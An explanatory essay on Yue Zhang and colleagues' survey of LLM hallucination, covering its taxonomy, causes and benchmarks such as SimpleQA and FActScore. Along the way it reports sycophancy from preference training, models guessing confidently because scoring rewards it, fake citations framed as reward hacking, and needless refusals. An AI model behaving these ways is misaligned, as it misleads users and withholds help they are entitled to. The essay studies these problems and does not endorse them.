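# Yue Zhang's survey of hallucination in large language models

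## Who is Yue Zhang, and what does the survey count as a hallucination?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. A model may cite a court case that never happened or change a name when summarising a document. Researchers call such output hallucination. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2023), by Yue Zhang, Yafu Li and colleagues, surveys the research on hallucination. It defines the term, sorts the suspected causes, and collects methods for measuring and reducing the problem.

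Zhang (章岳) was then a graduate student at Soochow University in China, advised by Zhenghua Li, and an intern at Tencent AI Lab, where eight of the other fourteen authors worked. Zhang's earlier research was on grammatical error correction, in which software finds and fixes mistakes in writing. The 2022 and 2023 publications on Zhang's homepage are mostly such work, much of it on Chinese: MuCGEC and NaSGEC, two datasets for testing correction systems, and SynGEC, a correction method that uses sentence syntax. The list also includes a decoding method for reducing hallucination, which Zhang published after the survey. By July 2024, Zhang's GitHub profile listed a new job as a researcher on ByteDance's Seed team and the nickname Hill, which is what 岳 means.

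A better-known computer scientist is also called Yue Zhang. Westlake University's page *Yue Zhang, Ph.D.* describes a tenured professor with a 2009 Oxford doctorate, whose name is 张岳. The surnames 章 and 张 are different characters, but both are written "Zhang" in the Latin alphabet. The professor is the last author of a related survey, *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which came out a month after *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. The journal's submission page for *Siren's Song* adds to the confusion by listing its corresponding author, Leyang Cui, under Westlake University. On the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, one page headed *Yue Zhang* points to eight other authors of that name.

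The survey grew out of a public reading list on GitHub that dates from 10 July 2023, according to RepositoryStats' record of *HillZhang1999 / llm-hallucination-survey*. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 3 September 2023 and a second version on 24 September. A year later they submitted it to the journal *Computational Linguistics*, which accepted a revised text on 12 June 2025. A third arXiv version followed that September, and the article appeared in the December 2025 issue. By then other researchers had been using the survey's vocabulary for two years. In *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) name it as one of two frequently cited surveys on the subject but argue that both define hallucination badly. The reading list had 1,082 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) in April 2026, according to SourcePulse's *llm-hallucination-survey*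 page.

### The four stages

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ to every candidate for the next one. The software picks a candidate, appends it and repeats. Pre-training sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web text. As Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the model acquires its grammar and knowledge of the world at this stage, but it learns only to continue text, and an answer is just one of many ways to continue a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes answers more likely by training the model on instructions paired with good responses. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers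 people prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The last stage, inference, is the use of the finished model, when the remaining choice is the decoding rule for picking each token from the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues organise much of the survey by these stages, placing each cause where it arises and each remedy where it applies.

### Three things an answer can conflict with

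Earlier researchers defined hallucinations by comparing output with a source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on automatic summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. A chatbot often has no source document, so Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with.

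An **input-conflicting hallucination** departs from what the user supplied, which is usually an instruction and some material to work on. An answer can depart from either. In the survey's example, a user asks for a summary of a short text about "my friend Hill" and basketball, and the model's summary is about Lucas. Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by giving it several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asking which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs did not mention.

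A **context-conflicting hallucination** contradicts what the model itself wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the NBA commissioner starts with Adam Silver, the current commissioner, but a few sentences later discusses Stern, his predecessor, as if they were the same person. Zhang and colleagues expect these errors mainly in long answers and long conversations.

A **fact-conflicting hallucination** contradicts established world knowledge. In the survey's example, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was. The model answers Queen Urraca of Castile, an error that a reader could not detect from the question and reply alone. The survey gives the correct answer as Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

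The opening figure of the 2023 version shows all three in one reply. A user asks for a dinner recipe. The model offers a lunch recipe for fried chicken with mashed potatoes, recommends tomatoes on the side, claiming they are rich in calcium, and closes by telling the user to enjoy the steak. Lunch conflicts with the request, the steak conflicts with the chicken, and the calcium claim conflicts with the facts.

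The three types of error take different evidence to catch. A reader can spot the lunch error by comparing the reply with the question, and the steak error by reading the reply alone, but checking the calcium claim takes a nutrition table, and somebody has to decide which table to trust. Zhang and colleagues say research has concentrated on fact-conflicting hallucination partly because no single authoritative reference exists and it is hard to choose a suitable one for each question. They add that factual errors do more damage in practical use, and that the other two types had already been studied a good deal in translation and summarisation. Most of the survey therefore concerns fact-conflicting hallucination.

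The types can overlap. For example, a reply that mistakes Stern for the current commissioner contradicts its own opening and is also false. The three labels describe what an answer conflicts with, not three separate faults inside the model.

### What the survey leaves out

Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from four other problems. The first is ambiguity, as when a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is the capital of a European country. That answer is true but useless, whereas "London" would be a hallucination. The second is incompleteness, as when a model announces four steps for changing a flat tyre and stops after two. They attribute this partly to training on clipped, conversational text and partly to models' difficulty with long inputs and outputs. The third is bias, as when a model describes a typical elementary school teacher as a patient, nurturing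 woman. The fourth is under-informativeness, when a model refuses to answer something it should be able to answer, such as which task was most popular in language processing in 2022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLHF can cause this by pushing a model too far towards an imperfect measure of what people like.

These distinctions are less clear than the examples suggest. A reply that is introduced as four steps but contains only two arguably contradicts itself, which would make it a context-conflicting hallucination. Answering "I don't know" is under-informative if the model had the answer and good behaviour if it did not, but a user cannot see which is the case. Separating under-informativeness from hallucination matters when comparing systems, because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

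### The definition of 2025

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues defined fact-conflicting hallucination as content "not faithful to established world knowledge". The journal version, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), widens the definition to content that is inconsistent with established world knowledge "or cannot be verified by it". They acknowledge that many researchers object to counting unverifiable content. A proposal for a research paper, for instance, may fit everything people know and still be impossible to look up. They count such content anyway because they want "a clear and actionable standard", but they concede that hallucinations are not always harmful and that a proposal like this may rest on widely accepted understanding.

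The rule does make long answers easier to check, because a checker can flag a doubtful sentence for lack of support without proving it false. It also catches pure inventions, which are hard to refute because nobody has written about things that don't exist. But under this definition, a hallucination is not necessarily an error. A new hypothesis counts as a hallucination until someone tests it, and stops being one if it turns out to be right.

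I also doubt that the standard is very clear. Whether a claim can be verified depends on which sources are available, and Zhang and colleagues describe the difficulty of choosing those sources a few lines later. They also don't follow the wider rule consistently, since the paragraph that explains this type of hallucination opens by describing it as text that contradicts established knowledge.

### Rival ways of dividing the field

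The older scheme, from Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), has two classes. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim the source neither supports nor contradicts. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a summary of the same article adds a claim about China testing a COVID-19 vaccine. Ji and colleagues noted that such additions may be true and even useful as background.

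The input-conflicting type combines these two classes. Changing Hill to Lucas is intrinsic, while Eihei-ji is extrinsic because the paragraphs never gave that detail. Combining them obscures a difference, since a summary that contradicts its source has failed whatever the facts are, but one that adds to its source may have told the reader something true.

Huang and colleagues divide hallucination into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Factuality failures include contradiction, such as naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, and fabrication, such as attributing the extinction of a nonexistent "Parisian tiger" to the Eiffel Tower. Faithfulness failures have three subtypes. A model can ignore its instruction, for example by answering a question it was told to translate. It can also misreport a supplied text or contradict its own reasoning, as in a solution that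 reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. Huang and colleagues describe the survey by Zhang's group as closely aligned with their own, and the two schemes cover nearly the same errors. However, Huang and colleagues separate false claims from unverifiable ones, while the 2025 definition in Zhang's survey groups them together.

Bang and colleagues, including Ziwei Ji of the 2022 survey, object to the reference point. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or input, and treat factual error as a different problem. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were Tokyo, 2021. That answer is wrong after the Paris games of 2024, but they do not call it a hallucination because it matches the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination under their definition. If a document places the 2024 games on Mars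 and a model is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but inconsistent with the input.

The table applies each set of definitions to the same outputs.

| Output | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary turns Hill into Lucas | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness (context) | Intrinsic |
| An answer about Silver slides into Stern | Context-conflicting | Faithfulness (logic) | No clear place |
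| A description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist | Fact-conflicting | Factuality (fabrication) | Extrinsic |
| "Tokyo", from a model with data up to 2023 | Fact-conflicting | Factuality (contradiction) | Not a hallucination |
| "Paris", against a document that puts the games on Mars | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness (context) | Intrinsic |

Bang and colleagues' best argument is that invention and missing knowledge need different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure prevents inventions but doesn't add the missing knowledge, which access to current documents can supply. If a single score covers both problems, developers can't tell which one they have fixed. Bang and colleagues also point out that world knowledge can be disputed, whereas a model's training data is at least definite.

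The training data is a definite standard, but outsiders can seldom inspect it. Bang and colleagues work around this in their benchmark by assuming that the training data includes Wikipedia and by asking about things that do not exist. Their definition also excludes any claim that some part of the training data supports, so a popular myth copied faithfully from the web would not count as a hallucination, even though it is as false to the reader as an invented claim. The broad definition suits a survey about why models state falsehoods, as long as nobody expects one remedy to fix every kind of error it covers.

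In the survey from the other Yue Zhang's group, Wang and colleagues treat hallucination as one topic within the larger problem of factuality, while *Siren's Song* treats factual error as one kind of hallucination. Wang and colleagues still count some outputs without factual errors as hallucinations. In their example, a model asked for a fairy tale about a rabbit and a wolf becoming friends writes about a rabbit and a dog. Neither group counts "I don't know" as a hallucination.

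### "Context" changes its meaning

Later papers have adopted the survey's labels but not always its definitions. Zhang and colleagues use "context" in context-conflicting to mean the model's own earlier output. *OnionEval* (2025), a test of smaller models, keeps that meaning, as does *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), which also splits the fact-conflicting type to separate out "stubborn" errors, which a model repeats each time it answers afresh. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses all three labels but defines context-conflicting hallucination as contradicting information provided by the user, which makes it hard to distinguish from the input-conflicting type. Its explanation, that models lose consistency over long conversations, still fits the original definition.

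The meaning of "input-conflicting" has also changed. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used a language model to sort hallucinations into the three types, with instructions that describe the input-conflicting type as a case where "the model does not answer the question". Zhang and colleagues would classify many such replies as ambiguity or under-informativeness, which they don't count as hallucination.

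Part of the confusion over "context" probably comes from Huang and colleagues, who use "context inconsistency" for conflict with a supplied text. The name is reasonable, but it is very similar to the survey's label for self-contradiction, so readers can misinterpret figures that use it. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from one model with the errors marked passage by passage, uses "context inconsistency" for faulty grounding and assigns it 27.4% of the marked passages, rising to 60.9% on questions about Islam. Reading those figures as rates of self-contradiction would greatly overstate the problem. The collection's closest category to self-contradiction is logical inconsistency, which is grouped with nonsensical and irrelevant replies in the remaining 2.6%.

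## Where do hallucinations come from?

Zhang and colleagues trace hallucination to four sources, which their 2023 version labels parametric memorization, overinflated self-confidence, misleading alignment and generation-time risk. A model may lack a fact or have learned a false one, and it may be overconfident in what it has learned. Its training as an assistant may teach it to give confident answers it has no basis for, and generating an answer token by token may lead it into error. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) instead sorts causes by data, training and inference, and allows one error to have causes at several stages. The four sources in Zhang's survey overlap in the same way, and overconfidence in particular partly results from the other three.

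### Missing and false knowledge

A model stores what it learned in pre-training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to predict text, rather than in a separate list of facts. A word that often appears near another is a good prediction even if the two don't have the relationship a question asks about. If web pages mention Australia with Sydney far more often than with Canberra, "Sydney" becomes a likely answer to a question about the capital. The survey's main evidence is a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, who found that models sometimes treat words that are close together, or often occur together, as if they stated a fact. McKenna and colleagues (2023) found a similar bias when they asked models whether one sentence follows from another. The models were more likely to answer "yes" when their training data contained the second sentence.

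*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) extends this into a general account, in which phrases in the prompt raise the probability of whatever the model learned to associate with them. In one of the paper's examples, mentioning *The Lion King* strengthens the association with Elton John. The account also covers the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on a fact in one order may fail when a user asks for it in the other, because learned associations run in one direction.

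The training text includes web pages with outdated and invented claims. Dziri and colleagues (2022) argued that models repeat such errors and can amplify them.

Rarely mentioned facts are a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues built a test called Head-to-Tail, which groups people, places and other entities by popularity, and Zhang and colleagues report that models still did poorly on the middle ("torso") and bottom ("tail") groups. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and university, and none gave the right title or year.

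### Overconfidence

Gaps in a model's knowledge would do little harm if the model replied "I don't know" when it reached them. Its ability to do this depends on how well it can identify the limits of its knowledge, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) that models can evaluate their own answers and judge whether they know something. Kadavath and colleagues measured the first ability with P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. They measured the second with P(IK), short for "I know", for which they trained a predictor to estimate whether the model can answer a question, using the share of correct answers among repeated samples as the target. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) instead trained a small classifier, or probe, on a model's activations, the numbers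 its layers compute while processing text, to tell true statements from false ones.

Later work confirms that a model's token probabilities carry some information about whether its answer is correct. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) scored answers from six small Llama and Qwen models by the average log-probability of their tokens. The chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5.

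The same models can rank their answers well and still be badly overconfident. A model that gives 85% confidence to its wrong answers and 95% to its right ones ranks them perfectly but is far too sure of the wrong ones. *CalibraRL* (2026) found roughly this pattern in a model answering from retrieved documents. Accuracy rose with confidence, but the two differed by about 32 percentage points on average, and many wrong answers had confidence above 80%. Larger models have the problem too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 factual questions under a scoring rule stated in the prompt. When an error lost three or nine times as many points as a correct answer gained, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a model that always abstained would have done.

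A model can carry a signal of error and still assert the falsehood because nothing in the decoding procedure converts uncertainty into an expression of doubt. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known. Its answers on three attempts were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates. But the decoding rule has to pick one token at each step, and the resulting date looks just as definite as Einstein's birthday would. The model outputs "I don't know" only if training has made those words likely in that situation.

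*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* directly supports this explanation. Training a model to abstain on questions with a weak signal reduced hallucination, with about seven useful corrections for each correct answer lost. Giving those questions extra weight in ordinary training had no effect.

Researchers are less certain what the internal signal represents. Cheang and colleagues (2026) conclude that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If so, a probe may detect that a model has recalled something about a familiar person without detecting that the detail is wrong, and it would work best on unfamiliar names. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) found that probes that reached an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is perfect) on one benchmark did not transfer to others, which is hard to reconcile with a general internal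 marker of truth.

### Alignment training

John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2023 that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. Fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, in which a learner imitates demonstrations. Suppose an annotator answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". If the model learned that fact in pre-training, the example trains it to state what it has learned. If not, the example trains it to produce a specific place name without any basis, and that habit can carry over to other questions. The annotator cannot tell which is happening, because they do not know which facts the model learned in pre-training.

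Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S. First they estimated what the model knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set took one greedy answer (always the most probable token) and sixteen random samples. This gave four categories:

- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer was always right (24% of questions).
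- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer was sometimes right (23%).
- WeaklyKnown: only sampling ever gave the right answer (17%).
- Unknown: no attempt was right (36%).

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size, varying the share of Unknown examples. The test questions did not overlap with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy for datasets drawn from a single category. The first figure in each cell is for training stopped at its best point, after five to ten passes through the data, and the second is for fifty passes.

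| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

The last row is the striking one. After long training on facts it did not know, the model got 44% of the easiest questions wrong, although it had answered all of them reliably before fine-tuning. The model learned Unknown examples slowly, and the damage came only as it learned them. For the mixed datasets, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear equation,

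$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the dataset and each $N$ counts the examples of that kind the model had learned. It explained 86% of the variation. Learning an unknown fact cost about as much accuracy as learning a known one gained.

The harm also spread to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, with a smaller coefficient of −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds in general. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it directly. The ordinary fine-tuned model answered every test question at both stopping points, so nobody saw it switch from abstaining to inventing answers. Its accuracy fell on facts it used to get right, and forgetting could produce the same result. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and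 How to Fix It* (2026) includes a "forgetting law" in its analysis.

Two other results fit the behavioural explanation better. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model's replies to questions it cannot answer resemble the replies given for unknown examples in its fine-tuning data. In a dataset that was half Unknown examples, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those examples with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer then stayed at 61.8% however long they trained, whereas without the replacement it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. With the replacement, though, the model answered only 56% to 59% of the questions. All of this comes from one model and short factual questions, and stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

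RLHF adds a different problem, **sycophancy**, the tendency to favour a user's view over the truth. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Unlike the birthday error, this can happen when the model has the correct information. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* considers sycophancy especially dangerous for researchers who present an interpretation and ask for criticism, because the model tends to confirm their view.

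Training on human preferences also affects tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their choices learn the same bias. This may explain some of the overconfidence described above. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

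### Errors made while generating

Most chatbots choose each token by sampling, usually from the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to $p$ (top-p). Sampling makes text more varied, but a model that assigns a 70% probability to the right name and 30% to a wrong one will sometimes print the wrong one. Lee and colleagues (2022) found top-p sampling less factual than greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison with the same result on several benchmarks.

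Randomness can explain only part of the problem, though. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, greedy decoding never gave the right answer to 53% of the questions, which made up the WeaklyKnown and Unknown groups. For the WeaklyKnown group, the right answer appeared only with sampling.

Generating text in order can also cause hallucinations, because later tokens depend on earlier ones and ordinary decoding never goes back to delete them. If a model begins its reply to "Is 97 a prime number?" with "No", the most natural continuation is a reason, so it may offer a false factorisation that it would have rejected if asked about it separately. Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues, a different group from the survey's, named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified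 it with at least one false claim. When tested on whether they could recognise those claims as false, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Missing knowledge does not easily explain errors that the model can identify on its own. However, Muru Zhang and colleagues designed the questions to provoke such errors, so the percentages don't measure how common snowballing is in ordinary use. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* describes the same effect when the first mistake is a false premise in the user's question.

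### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a more general explanation in two parts. In the first, they show that pre-training would lead a model to make errors even if every sentence in its training data were true.

They start by turning generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take a mixture of texts, half of them valid examples from the training distribution and half random errors, and ask of each one, "Is it valid?" Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid texts. Kalai and colleagues prove that

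$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate as an "is it valid" classifier. The fraction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Pre-training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities.

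A calibrated model that cannot tell true statements from false ones must also generate false ones. A stranger's birthday, unlike spelling, follows no pattern that a model can learn. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gave an earlier version of the result that did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers.

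This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would be a poor model of language. Later training could in principle move a model toward this behavior.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models often guess instead of abstaining because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. On the factual test SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose the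 ones that guess.

The pre-training result mainly supports the survey's first source, and implies that clean data would not remove it. The argument about scoring supports the third, but attributes the problem to the incentives behind alignment rather than to unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data. Together they suggest that overconfidence is more a consequence than a separate cause. They give less weight to the fourth source, generating text one token at a time, because the proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, however it generates.

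Kalai and colleagues also discuss a cause that fits none of the four very well. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and they suggest this is because it receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

In a 2025 talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the work names two contributing factors, inability to retrieve a fact and a reward for answering anyway, without separating them by experiment. Some experimental evidence supports the role of reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced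 wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a language model has no way to detect that an answer lacks grounding, so a model rewarded for abstaining only learns another pattern of words. The first claim is too strong, because token probabilities alone separate right answers from wrong ones well above chance. The second is more plausible, because a model can learn to abstain on the kinds of questions its training marked as doubtful and still give ungrounded answers to unfamiliar ones, much as Preiß's probes failed when the benchmark changed.

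## How are hallucinations measured?

Zhang and colleagues divide hallucination tests into generation and discrimination tests. In a generation test, the model writes an answer and a grader judges whether it is true. In a discrimination test, the model has to tell true statements from false ones it is given. The survey illustrates both with the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" In the generation form, the grader compares the model's answer with a list of acceptable ones, such as "Nothing happens" or "The watermelon seeds will be excreted". In the discrimination form, the model picks one of four options: the seeds pass through your digestive system, you grow watermelons in your stomach, you get sick, or you have bad dreams.

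Discrimination tests are easy to grade because software only has to check which option the model chose. Generation tests are closer to ordinary use, since people don't give a chatbot a list of answers to pick from. Of the fourteen tests the survey lists, eight use discrimination only, five use generation only, and one offers both.

HaluEval, a discrimination test with 35,000 examples, tests whether a model can tell if a given text contains hallucinated information. ChatGPT produced many of the false texts. FACTOR, another discrimination test, instead compares the probability the model assigns to a true continuation of a Wikipedia passage with the probabilities it assigns to false ones.

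### Three tests, step by step

TruthfulQA comes in both forms. Its 817 questions, including the one about watermelon seeds, are built around common falsehoods that a model may have learned in pre-training. In the generation form, human graders check each answer against a reliable source and give it one of thirteen labels. The designers also trained a version of GPT-3 on these judgements, and its true-or-false verdicts matched the human ones on 90–96% of the answers used to check it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) list TruthfulQA among the tests on which modern models score too high to be told apart.

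FActScore tests longer answers, in which true and false claims appear side by side. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a biography of a named person.
2. A person or program splits the biography into atomic facts, each making a single claim. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one fact about her birthplace and one about her prizes.
3. A retrieval program finds relevant passages in a reference source.
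4. A grader uses the passages to mark each fact as supported or not supported.

The score is the share of facts that the source supports, so a biography with 30 supported facts out of 40 scores 75%. Omissions don't lower the score, so a single true sentence would score 100%. True facts that are missing from the source do lower it, in line with the survey's 2025 decision to count unverifiable claims as hallucinations. A later test, SAFE, has a language model run a series of Google searches instead of relying on a fixed source.

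*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulties of long text by using only short questions with a single answer. Its test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions. The person who wrote each question saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and Wei and colleagues discarded the question if the two people disagreed. Because this process selected difficult questions, a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong.

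ChatGPT grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

If $c$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the model is right on $c/(c+i+n)$ of all questions and on $c/(c+i)$ of those it attempts. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of these two shares, an average that gives more weight to the lower one:

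$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

Suppose model A gets 40 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong and skips 20, while model B gets 38 right and 2 wrong and skips 60. A has higher plain accuracy, but B has a much higher F-score. The last row of the table gives B's scores if it guesses at all 60 skipped questions and gets 18 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Accuracy | F-score | Right minus wrong |
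|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 44.4% | 0 |
| B | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38% | 54.3% | 36 |
| B, guessing | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56% | 56.0% | 12 |

B's F-score goes up even though it now gives 44 wrong answers instead of 2, so the F-score weakens the incentive to guess without removing it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that guessing always helps the score when the model is more than 50% sure. But a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds about half the current F-score, a threshold of 27% for B.

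Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. The last column uses a penalty of one point, and B loses by guessing. With a penalty of nine points, a model must get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero, and none of the eight models they tested did.

Wei and colleagues also used SimpleQA to measure calibration. Models asked to state their confidence as a percentage consistently overstated it. When they asked models each question 100 times, answers that came up more often were more likely to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

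### Who grades the answers?

Researchers usually treat human judgement as the standard for checking automatic graders. Zhang and colleagues point out that human grading is expensive, because each new model needs a new round of labelling, and that annotators can disagree. People also make mistakes. When Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, six of the answers contradicted the source that person had cited. From the same check, they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources conflict.

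Rule-based grading is consistent and takes few resources. It works well for multiple choice, where the rule counts correct choices. For free text, common rules such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording two texts share, which doesn't reliably show whether a text is true. Changing "Hill" to "Lucas" alters one word of a summary and makes it false. "Nothing happens" and "The watermelon seeds will be excreted" are both acceptable answers to the same question but share no words.

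Many recent tests use a language model as the grader because it can recognise a paraphrase, but the grader's errors then affect the score. Zhang and colleagues warn that automatic grades don't fully match human ones, and that their reliability varies with the subject and with the model that wrote the text.

The grader closely matches human judgment on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two. However, in their check with the third person, ChatGPT marked 56 of the 1,000 answers as incorrect, but 15 of those were right. A small overall error rate can still distort the count of wrong answers, which is what matters for hallucination.

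To find replies that the grader graded inconsistently, Haas and colleagues had it grade each reply ten times with high randomness, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Some of these replies gave approximate numbers. For example, a model answered that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars in an hour, while the reference answer is 200. Other replies were vague, and the grader was inconsistent about whether they counted as attempts.

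Haas and colleagues then replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, which alone raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. They also changed the rule for replies that list several candidates without choosing one. Graders mark such a reply incorrect under SimpleQA's original instructions but not attempted under the new ones, so the same reply can count as a hallucination in one version and an abstention in the other.

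Monperrus (2026) tested model graders on his own biography, which he could check himself. The best graders identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93, though facts about one person are a narrow sample. Errors of this size matter little when two models are 20 points apart, but they could reverse the order of models separated by a point or two.

### Does recognising falsehoods mean avoiding them?

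Zhang and colleagues list how to measure hallucinations as an open question. Their 2025 results table, now mainly of historical interest, gives scores for three models on both HaluEval and SimpleQA.

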